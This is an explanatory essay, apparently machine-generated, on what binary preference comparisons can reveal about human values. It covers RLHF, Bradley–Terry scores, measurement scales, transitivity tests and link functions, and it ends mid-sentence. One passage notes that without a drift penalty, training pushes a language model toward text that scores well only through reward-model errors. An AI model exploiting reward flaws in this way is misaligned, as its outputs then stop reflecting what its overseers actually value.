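# What Binary Comparisons Can and Cannot Reveal About Human Values

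## What a comparison records and what it means to recover a preference

A binary comparison presents a person with two options and records only which one they choose. Psychologists have used such comparisons since the 1920s to measure attitudes and sensations, and AI developers now use them to learn which language model outputs people prefer. The developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to the answers and then train the model to produce text with a high score. This practice, called reward learning, treats the score as a measure of what people value. Whether the answers justify this depends on which feature of a preference one wants to know. The usual comparisons can fully determine some features, but they could not determine others even if everyone alive answered every possible question.

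### From a label to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a mole that has changed shape needs a doctor's attention. This request is the prompt, and the language model generates two responses to it. Response A is two lines of plain advice to book an appointment this week. Response B is a longer, gentler account of what moles are, with the same advice at the end. A paid labeler reads both and picks A. The data set gains one entry, which contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It does not record the labeler's reasons or any hesitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labelers sometimes favor a response because its length makes it look helpful, or because it sounds confident though it is wrong. These choices produce entries of the same form as any other.

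*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the version of the procedure that became the template for later work. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. The developers trained a language model to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking breaks down into pairs, so four ranked responses yield six comparisons. The developers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model, called the policy, generated responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy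 toward responses with higher scores. Labelers preferred the output of a small model trained this way to the output of GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

The last step also penalizes the language model for drifting far from the starting model. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without this penalty, training drives the language model toward text that scores well only because of errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimization uses the same labels but skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to the starting model.

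Developers use comparisons mainly where they have no correct answer to check against. A program can check a sum or run a test on code, but no such check exists for which of two poems is better, an example from Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Some developers have a language model, rather than a person, pick the better response. This changes whose preferences the labels reflect but not the fitting procedure.

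Labelers often give more than one bit of information. Lambert describes interfaces with a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces the labeler to pick a direction. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward. The result is in effect a forced choice, a binary comparison in which the person may not answer "equal" or "cannot decide." Ouyang and colleagues say their own labels represented the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not any broader notion of human values, which may include more than preferences.

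### Preferences, numbers and scales

A preference relation specifies, for any two options, whether the person considers the first at least as good as the second. If the relation holds in both directions, the person considers the two options equally good. The relation is complete if it holds in at least one direction for every pair. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Pairs that developers extract from a ranking are automatically transitive, whatever the labeler would have answered if asked about each pair separately, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

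A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and the same number for equally good ones. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measurement for decisions with several criteria, states that for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. This is a representation theorem, a proof that numbers of a certain form can describe any choices that obey certain conditions. The accompanying uniqueness theorem states which changes to the numbers leave the description equally correct, which in this case are all changes that keep the order.

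The Mohs scale of mineral hardness shows how little information such numbers carry. Mineralogists test hardness by scratching one mineral with another, and the harder mineral marks the softer one. The scale runs from talc at 1 through fluorite at 4, apatite at 5 and orthoclase at 6 up to diamond at 10. The scratch test shows only which mineral is harder, so the scale would have described the same scratches equally well if Mohs had given diamond the number 400. A scale like this, in which only the order of the numbers carries information, is called ordinal.

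Temperature scales record more than order. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of the unit, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86, but the two steps remain equal. Temperature is therefore an interval scale, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but ratios of differences also carry information. That information comes from observations that scratching minerals doesn't provide. For example, mixing equal amounts of water at 10 and 30 degrees Celsius gives water at very nearly 20 degrees. The numbers have to match this result as well as the order from cold to warm, and most order-preserving changes would break the match.

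A claim about fitted scores is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of the numbers. "Diamond is harder than talc" passes this test, but "twenty degrees is twice as warm as ten" fails when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, since 68 is not twice 50. Claims about averages can fail less obviously. Talc and diamond average 5.5 on the Mohs scale, which is more than apatite's 5. If apatite were renumbered 5.9, it would still sit between fluorite and orthoclase and every scratch test would give the same result, but the claim about the average would be false.

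Reward learning depends on averages of this sort. Policy training raises the average reward over many responses, so it must rank a policy that always produces a middling answer against one that alternates between the best answer and the worst. If the reward is only ordinal, the data do not determine which policy is better, and the ranking depends on arbitrary numbers from the fitting procedure.

### Shortage of data and lack of identifiability

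A feature of a person's preferences is identifiable when no two different values of that feature would produce the same distribution of answers. This definition deliberately ignores all practical limits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states it in terms of infinite, exhaustive samples and treats identifiability as a property of the assumed way in which people choose, so a better learning algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable feature identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the same point about rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two rewards induce exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. Like uniqueness theorems, their results state that a given source of data determines the reward up to specified transformations.

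An example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, with five straight rods, shows that more data would not solve this problem. Comparing the rods side by side, two at a time, gives their order from rod 1, the shortest, to rod 5, the longest. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit these comparisons, but so do 10, 91, 92, 93 and 100, and countless other sets of numbers. Repeating the comparisons a million times would not rule out any of them.

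Rods can also be placed end to end and the combinations compared. Rods 1 and 5 together are longer than rods 3 and 4 together. That rules out the second set of numbers, which gives 110 for the longer combination and 185 for the shorter. A new set, 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29, fits every observation in the example as well as the first set does. The two remaining sets differ only on a comparison that nobody has made, rods 2 and 3 against rods 1 and 4. The first set gives a tie at 35, and the new one gives 33 against 32. The ambiguity comes from a shortage of data, since making that comparison would eliminate at least one of the two sets. With enough copies of a standard rod, the lengths can be measured as precisely as anyone likes, once someone has chosen a unit.

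Every observation in the example reports only which object is longer. Comparing single rods gave their order, and comparing combined rods gave their lengths, so the gain came entirely from changing the objects. The same is true of preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot list several ways to get from an ordinal scale to a stricter one: people can compare gambles over the options, judge whether one difference is larger than another, or compare options that vary along several dimensions. The first and third need only ordinary choices between two things. Whether one bit per question can reveal a numerical scale therefore depends on what the questions compare.

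### Single answers and choice frequencies

Claims about what comparisons reveal usually presuppose one of two idealized data sets. In the first, each pair has a single, error-free answer, so the data set is the preference relation itself (without ties, if the choice was forced). In the second, each pair has an exact choice frequency, the share of times one option is chosen over the other, across repetitions or across people. Choice frequencies are numerical even before anyone fits a score. They distinguish a response that wins 51 percent of the time from one that wins 99 percent of the time, which would look identical if the data recorded only the usual winner. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the choice frequency as the basic object that comparison data encode, whatever process generated the data. It defines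 this frequency as the proportion of entries with a given prompt and pair of responses in which the first response won.

Real data sets rarely resemble either ideal. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons received a label from only one contractor, because of cost. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a second labeler would have disagreed with roughly one label in four. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as N responses with N/2 comparisons, each response appearing once. It contrasts this with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times. Each chatbot there appeared in over 26,000 matches on average, so the frequencies are visible in the data.

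Some data sets have several labels per pair, though developers do not always keep them. MultiPref has four for each comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) drew one of the four at random to imitate typical practice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) sought three to five annotators for each pair, then averaged the three most similar judgments and set the outliers aside. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed actual label frequencies, so it discarded most of the comparisons in one source data set because they had only one label. Even a pair with two labels can only show a frequency of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

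The frequencies in ordinary reward learning are therefore inferences. A reward model computes its score from features of the text, so similar responses tend to receive similar scores, and labels on similar pairs substitute for repeated labels on one pair. Suppose 100 labelers each compare a different pair of responses, and 82 prefer the plain medical advice to the gentle advice. The fitted model will then predict, for each pair, about an 82 percent chance that a labeler prefers the plain response. That prediction is reliable only to the extent that the pairs and the labelers are alike in the ways that affect the choice.

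### The Bradley–Terry formula

Nearly all of this work connects scores to frequencies through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two options, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equivalently, the log odds of the choice, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice frequencies, equal the difference between the scores. If the scores are 1.0 and −0.5, the difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the probability of choosing the higher-scored option is 1/1.22, or about 82 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, since the formula uses only the difference.

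To fit a reward model, developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. When one pair has many labels, the best-fitting score difference is the one whose predicted probability equals the observed frequency. When a pair has only one label, the observed frequency is 100 percent, and fitting that label alone would push the two scores apart without limit. The difference stays finite mostly because the network is also fitted to other pairs whose texts share features with these, and because early stopping and other constraints limit training.

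Rawat gives an example of what the formula leaves undetermined. An operator may keep or replace an engine, and the engine's mileage serves as the prompt. At low mileage, keeping has a reward of 1.0 and replacing −0.5; at high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. Recovering the rewards through direct preference optimization gives 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. Within each mileage, the difference between the two rewards is preserved, at 1.5 and 0.7, and so is every choice probability. But keeping the engine originally had a higher reward at low mileage than at high, and in the recovered rewards this order is reversed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt, and that developers should judge the model by its predictions on unseen pairs and the behavior it produces, without treating its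 raw score as an absolute utility.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues observe that it does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result, and a shift that is constant within a prompt does not change which response to that prompt is best. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, because it is used to pick out good responses. That is correct for choosing the best of several finished responses, but training a policy under a penalty for drift also depends on the size of the reward differences. In Rawat's example, with the penalty weight at 0.5, a reward difference of 1.5 multiplies the starting model's odds of keeping the engine by $e^{3}$, about 20. Doubling every reward preserves the order but raises the factor to $e^{6}$, about 400, which makes the trained policy far more lopsided.

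The data record only that the labeler chose the plain answer about the mole, which leaves much about their preferences unknown. Their choices among many such answers may or may not follow a consistent order. The strength of the preference is also unknown, since they may have thought the plain answer slightly better or vastly better. Plainness and gentleness may each add a fixed amount to an answer's value, or the value of one may depend on how much of the other is present. The labeler may have found the two answers incomparable, neither better nor equally good, and clicked on one because the form required it. The choice may also have depended on context, such as the lack of a third answer or the order of presentation, and another labeler might have chosen differently.

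## Rank order

Suppose a labeler compares every pair in a set of responses to one prompt, never makes a mistake and never changes their mind. If the labeler's choices contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they determine a ranking of the responses and nothing else.

### Building scores from answers

The theorem linking utility functions to complete and transitive preferences has a short proof for a finite set of options. One half is immediate because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large" is transitive. Any preferences that a utility function represents are therefore complete and transitive.

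The other half builds the numbers by counting. Let each option x have a score u(x) equal to the number of options that x is at least as good as, including itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x's count includes every option in y's count, so u(x) is at least u(y). If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is at least as good as x, so y's count includes every option in x's count as well as y itself, which x's count lacks. That makes u(y) larger than u(x). The scores therefore order the options exactly as the person does. When there are no ties, counting wins gives the same order. If the labeler prefers the plain answer about the mole to the gentle one, and prefers both to an answer that advises waiting a month, the three answers have 2, 1 and 0 wins.

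As with the Mohs scale, any change that keeps the order of the scores, known as a strictly increasing transformation, gives another correct set of scores. The uniqueness theorem shows that no other change does. If u and v describe the same preferences, options with equal u are equally good and so have equal v, and an option with higher u also has higher v. The rule that takes each value of u to the matching value of v is therefore strictly increasing.

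### A coin toss between the best and the worst

Suppose the worst, middle and best of three responses have scores 0, 1 and 3. The scores 0, 2 and 3 give the same ranking, so they fit every comparison between the responses equally well. Suppose also that one policy always gives the middle response, and another tosses a fair coin between the best and the worst. The coin toss averages 1.5 under both sets of scores, so it is better than the middle response when the middle response scores 1 and worse when the middle response scores 2.

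The same problem arises with other odds. The gamble is worth as much as the middle response when the chance of getting the best response is one third under the first set of scores, and two thirds under the second. Since the middle score can be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the ranking, the break-even chance can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Rank order alone settles some comparisons between policies. With three ranked responses, a policy that gives the best one half the time and the middle one otherwise beats a policy that splits evenly between the middle and the worst, under any scores that fit the ranking. In general, one policy beats another under all such scores if, for each response in the ranking, it is at least as likely to produce a response that good or better, and strictly more likely for at least one. When neither policy has this advantage, some scores that fit the ranking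 favor one and some favor the other.

### When order is enough

The same response to a prompt scores highest in both sets of scores. Rank order would also be enough for unlimited training on a single prompt, because the policy with the highest average score would always give the best response. It is not enough when the developer cannot have the best response to every prompt and has to compromise.

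Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) base a training method on rank order in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on Bradley–Terry models. Their criterion, order consistency, requires the learned reward to rank any two prompt–response pairs as the true reward does, so the learned reward is a strictly increasing transformation of the true one. They argue that this is enough for methods that sample many responses and keep the best, and for contextual bandits, in which an algorithm observes a situation, picks one action and receives a reward. Instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without access to the other response, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward.

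The team compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two data sets. Existing reward models labeled the data in place of humans, with error rates from 5 to 38 percent. The team then used each fitted reward to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and scored the pick with a stand-in reward model. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

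These results support the argument for picking one response out of many, which is the use the team tested. The runs do not cover reinforcement learning, where the size of reward differences matters, partly because running it 12,000 times would have cost too much. The simulated labelers also judged responses by a numerical reward, which guaranteed a consistent order for the method to find.

The defense fails once a developer must accept a worse response to one prompt to get a better response to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm that uses only the direction of each comparison can select the most preferred model for every possible preference over models and every set of available models. No such algorithm exists because different preferences over models can produce identical comparison data. The available models are those that the network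 can represent and that stay close enough to the starting model.

In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves spelling and style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. If the correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, the first model is far better. If the correction were worth only 0.3, the second model would be better, but the labels would be the same. Even a single ranking of all responses to all prompts would not show which model is better, because it would not include the sizes of these gains.

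Such trade-offs also occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimization. They measured loss, which is higher when the model predicts the labels poorly. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts rose. This shows that training improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, with no data on which mattered more, though it doesn't prove that the model's answers to the prompts with higher loss got worse.

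### Checking for cycles

Binary answers can refute transitivity. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) note in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that three options allow eight patterns of forced choices, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Adding options makes the test much stricter. Ten options make 45 pairs, and only about one in ten million of the possible answer patterns is free of cycles. A person who answers all 45 questions without a cycle is almost certainly not choosing at random.

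Ordinary reward-learning data rarely permit this test. If each response appears in only one comparison, no three responses have all been compared with one another. Sorting algorithms can rank 1,000 responses with roughly 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500, but they infer the remaining results by assuming transitivity, so they never collect the comparison that would complete a cycle. To find out whether labelers' preferences are transitive, a developer has to collect complete sets of comparisons for that purpose.

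A forced choice imposes completeness. Someone who finds three responses equally good and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, even though judging them equally good is transitive. A cycle in forced choices is therefore evidence that the person either lacks a strict ranking of all the options or makes errors in reporting it, but it does not show which. The same problem arises when a person cannot rank the options at all.

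### Transitivity when answers vary

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so researchers restate transitivity in terms of choice frequencies. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires the frequency of x over z to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. If the first two frequencies are 60 and 70 percent, the third must be at least 50 percent under the weak condition and at least 70 percent under the strong one. The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions and also determines the third frequency, which is about 78 percent here, by adding the log odds of the first two.

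The strong condition can fail even when every individual has a consistent ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. The strong condition would require at least 84 percent for the last pair. Si shows that people with fixed rankings would produce exactly these numbers if 58 percent ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3 percent ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, 23 percent ranked fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16 percent ranked fruit snacks first and KitKat last. Another possible explanation is that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare.

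### Tversky's experiments

The best-known evidence that one person's preferences can form cycles comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed choices that should produce cycles in people who use a rule of thumb where they decide by the more important quality when the options differ greatly on it, and by the other quality when they differ only slightly. The first experiment used five gambles, labeled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, which made neighboring chances hard to tell apart.

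Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbors but chose e over a. They returned for five weekly sessions and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

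Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of those violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test. The first participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, yet chose e over a 85 percent of the time. When interviewed, another participant described the rule of thumb almost exactly but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

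The second experiment used hypothetical college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen of 36 undergraduates passed a similar screening, and each compared all ten pairs of five applicants three times. Between neighboring applicants, they chose the one with lower intellectual ability 140 times out of 180. Between the two extremes, they did so 2 times out of 45. About 31 percent of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent that Tversky estimated under weak stochastic transitivity. None of the participants had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it and asked to see the record.

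These experiments tested whether reliable cycles can occur, not how common they are. In a separate comparison with 36 new participants, 13 showed the pattern indicating a cycle on the original gambles. Only 6 did so when the steps in probability were larger, and 8 when the steps in prize money were smaller.

### Preferences that change from moment to moment

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not establish that anyone has intransitive preferences. In its example, a professor meets a student three days a week, teaches in a different building each day, and always picks the nearer of two offered places. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. The frequencies form a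 cycle, but each choice follows a ranking by distance. Majority votes in a group can form cycles in the same way.

Their alternative test assumes that the person has some strict ranking at every moment but that the ranking may change. If x ranks above y in 90 percent of a person's states of mind, and y above z in 90 percent, both must hold in at least 80 percent, and x ranks above z in all of those. Writing P(x,y) for the frequency of choosing x over y, the general condition is

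$$P(x,z) \ge P(x,y) + P(y,z) - 1.$$

For up to five options, frequencies could come from a mixture of rankings if they satisfy this condition for every three options. The professor's choices satisfy it. Frequencies of 90, 90 and 70 percent don't, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice frequencies that violated the condition, but only one violated it by more than chance could readily explain. The team then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of the original gambles, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as movie rentals. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the condition significantly, both from the same person. Simulations suggested that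 the test would detect about three quarters of violations drawn at random. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern had also failed.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on the reanalysis, describes the test as assuming that a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences on each choice. Preferences that drift slowly over a session would not fit that assumption.

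Later work has revived part of Tversky's conclusion. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed his gambles experiment and four replications, with usable data from 90 people. They compared transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in prize. For 26 people, the best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. Three of these were among Tversky's original eight, and none were among the 18 students in the 2011 replication. For another 15, the best-supported model violated only weak stochastic transitivity, which changing but transitive preferences could explain. Momentary changes therefore account for much of the apparent intransitivity, but probably not all of it. All these data come from gambles designed to produce cycles, so they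 are weak evidence of how often cycles occur among chatbot responses.

A reward model gives each response one number, so it produces a single ranking in all of these cases. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the professor's choices would give all three places the same score and predict 50 percent for every pair, which would hide the cycle. Even exact choice frequencies may not reveal which rankings a person moves between. Someone who ranks three responses ABC half the time and CBA the other half chooses each response in every pair 50 percent of the time. Someone who splits evenly between BAC and CAB produces the same frequencies, although the first person always puts B in the middle and the second never does.

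## Scores from choice frequencies

Given an assumption about how choice frequency depends on score, choice frequencies can determine the gaps between scores as well as the order of the scores. Suppose people choose response A over B 75 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each gap equals the log odds of the choice, so A scores ln 3 (about 1.10) above B, and B scores ln 1.5 (about 0.41) above C. If C scores 0, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.50. A policy that gives A or C by coin toss then averages 0.75, so by these scores it is better than a policy that always gives B, which the ranking alone could not show.

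### The cycle condition

Under the formula, any two of the frequencies also determine the third. Here the odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 4.5 to 1, so people should choose A over C about 82 percent of the time. If they choose A only 70 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three frequencies.

Let ℓ(A,B) be the log odds of choosing A over B, so that ℓ(B,A) is the same number with the opposite sign. Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared options. For three options, this means

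$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A)=0.$$

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a short proof. If scores exist, the sum is $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)$, which is zero. Conversely, suppose every cycle sums to zero. We can give one option a score of 0 and score any other option by adding up the log odds along a chain of compared pairs from it to the first. Any two chains give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a cycle, which sums to zero. Each option therefore has only one score, and the score differences match the log odds.

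The scores are unique up to an added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons connects any two options. If two sets of scores fit the same log odds, they have the same gap for each compared pair. The two sets therefore differ by the same amount for both options in the pair, and so for every option along a chain. If the options fall into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own arbitrary constant. Labelers never compare responses to different prompts, so the zero of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

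The proof assumes that no choice is unanimous, because a frequency of 100 percent has infinite log odds. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) extends the theorem to unanimous choices by adding a second utility function.

The condition is strict when people have compared many pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine independent gaps, so the frequencies have to satisfy 36 separate equations. If every pair has a known frequency, checking every set of three options is enough. But a data set in which each option appears in only one comparison contains no cycles, so scores exist whatever the frequencies are, and a perfect fit is no evidence for the formula.

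### Scores without a formula

The Bradley–Terry formula is one example of a link function, a rule that converts a score difference into a choice frequency. Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) dealt with the general case, in which the link is unknown and the only assumption is that a larger difference goes with a higher frequency. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates Debreu's theorem with two conditions. One is the quadruple condition, which concerns pairs of pairs. Writing P(A,B) for the frequency of choosing A over B, it requires for any four options that

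$$P(A,B)\ge P(C,D)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(A,C)\ge P(B,D).$$

If choice frequencies increase with score differences, then choosing A over B at least as often as C over D means that $u_A-u_B\ge u_C-u_D$. Rearranging gives $u_A-u_C\ge u_B-u_D$, so A must also be chosen over C at least as often as B is chosen over D. A researcher can test this condition without choosing a link function, because it only compares frequencies.

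Debreu's other condition, solvability, requires enough options to fill the gaps between choice frequencies. If people choose A over B 80 percent of the time and A over C 55 percent, then for every frequency in between, there must be some option D such that people choose A over D exactly that often. Together, the two conditions guarantee that options can be given scores such that ranking all pairs by score difference gives the same order as ranking them by choice frequency.

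Solvability makes it possible to measure differences in equal steps, as one measures length by laying copies of a rod end to end. The chain of steps starts with A, followed by an option that A beats 60 percent of the time, then an option that the second beats 60 percent of the time, and so on. Because equal frequencies mean equal differences, the options are evenly spaced, whatever the link is. The number of steps between two options measures the gap between them, and a frequency closer to 50 percent gives finer steps. The result is an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. The Bradley–Terry model leaves only the zero arbitrary because it assumes a particular link, which fixes the unit as one unit of log odds.

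A finite set of responses cannot satisfy solvability unless every frequency is 50 percent. Difference scores can exist without solvability, but the quadruple condition then no longer guarantees that they do, as Dana Scott showed in 1964.

The assumption that frequencies depend on score *differences* turns an ordinal scale into an interval scale. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, considers a weaker assumption, in which the frequency of choosing A over B rises with A's score and falls with B's, but need not depend on the difference. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores then fits equally well, because the link can be changed to keep the frequencies the same. Even perfectly known frequencies would therefore determine only the order of the scores.

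Some data rule out every increasing link. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other two gaps. Every increasing link therefore implies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the frequency of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the frequencies for A over B and B over C. The snack frequencies that Si discusses violate this condition, but they satisfy a moderate one, which requires only that the frequency for A over C be at least as high as the smaller of the two. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings with this pattern.

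Such failures often occur because people rarely choose an option that is obviously worse in some respect and better in none, even if the difference is tiny. Ryan's 2015 paper lists this as a major limitation of difference models. For example, suppose people are evenly split between a plain answer about the mole and a gentle one, and that correcting a typo in the plain answer makes it beat the original 99 percent of the time. Any increasing link then implies that the corrected answer beats the gentle one at least 99 percent of the time. But correcting a typo would hardly change the minds of people who prefer a gentle answer.

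### The choice of link

Even when a difference scale exists, the logistic link in the Bradley–Terry model remains an assumption. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, describe the usual justification for such links. It assumes that each time a person compares two options, they perceive each option's value as its score plus random noise and choose the option with the higher total. Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the noise was normally distributed, which gives a normal link. The logistic link follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. *Time will tell* (2018) classes both links as special cases of the difference model that goes back to Debreu.

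The frequency for a single pair can't be used to choose between links, because each link can fit it exactly. If A beats B 75 percent of the time, the gap is 1.10 under the logistic link and 0.67 under the normal link. The links make different predictions only when gaps are added together, as the table shows for a chain of options in which each beats the next 75 percent of the time. The Laplace link, which Makur and Singh also mention, approaches certainty more slowly than the normal link.

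| Link | Two steps apart | Three steps apart | Four steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 90.0% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Normal | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Laplace | 87.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |

The logistic and normal predictions for two steps differ by 1.1 percentage points. Making that difference twice the standard error takes about 2,800 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two frequencies are known exactly. When the gap is large, the links differ more, in relative terms, in how often they predict the weaker option will win. At four steps, it wins about one time in 82 under the logistic link and one time in 287 under the normal link. Developers rarely collect enough labels on such lopsided pairs to detect this difference.

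With only a few options, a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model does not establish the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose A beats B 75 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent and A beats C 82 percent. These frequencies match the logistic link almost exactly, and under that link the gap between A and B is 2.7 times the gap between B and C. If we assume only that the link is increasing, the first gap must be larger than the second, but it could be any multiple greater than one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit with a link that gives 60 percent for a difference of 1, 75 percent for 2 and 82 percent for 3. Scores of 11, 1 and 0 also fit, with a link that gives 60 percent for a difference of 1, 75 percent for 10 and 82 percent for 11. In both examples, a coin toss between A and C has a higher average score than B, but with scores of 2.1, 1 and 0, which also fit, that advantage almost disappears.

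More options narrow this range. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a result of this kind for language models with an unknown link. Suppose two sets of scores fit the same frequencies. Some increasing function m must then convert each difference in one set into the matching difference in the other. Since the A–C difference is the sum of the A–B and B–C differences in both sets, m has to satisfy

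$$m(s+t)=m(s)+m(t).$$

If the available responses cover enough combinations of s and t, the only increasing functions with this property multiply every difference by the same positive number. The scores are then determined except for one unit shared by all prompts and a separate zero for each prompt. The proof requires at least three responses to a prompt, so that differences can add up, and assumes the same link applies to every prompt.

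Kallus avoids the need for the missing unit by fixing the average amount of drift allowed rather than the weight of the drift penalty. Doubling every reward then doesn't change the best policy, because the penalty weight needed to stay within the limit doubles too. His methods learn the policy and the link together and, under further conditions, converge to the best policy within the limit.

Assuming the wrong link can distort the scores. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) reports simulations that compare a logistic model with a method that doesn't assume a particular link. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the logistic model's bias for one option's score exceeded 0.16, while the other method's biases were close to zero. When the noise was logistic, the logistic model usually had the smaller bias because the link it assumed was correct.

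A developer can also test a given link directly. Makur and Singh fit the best scores under that link and measure how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Doubling the number of options therefore helps as much as doubling the comparisons per pair, but it also increases the number of pairs. If the test rejects the logistic link, another link may still fit.

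### What training finds when no scores fit

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces scores whether or not the cycle condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, given enough data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice frequencies. If p is the true frequency for a pair and q is the model's prediction, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

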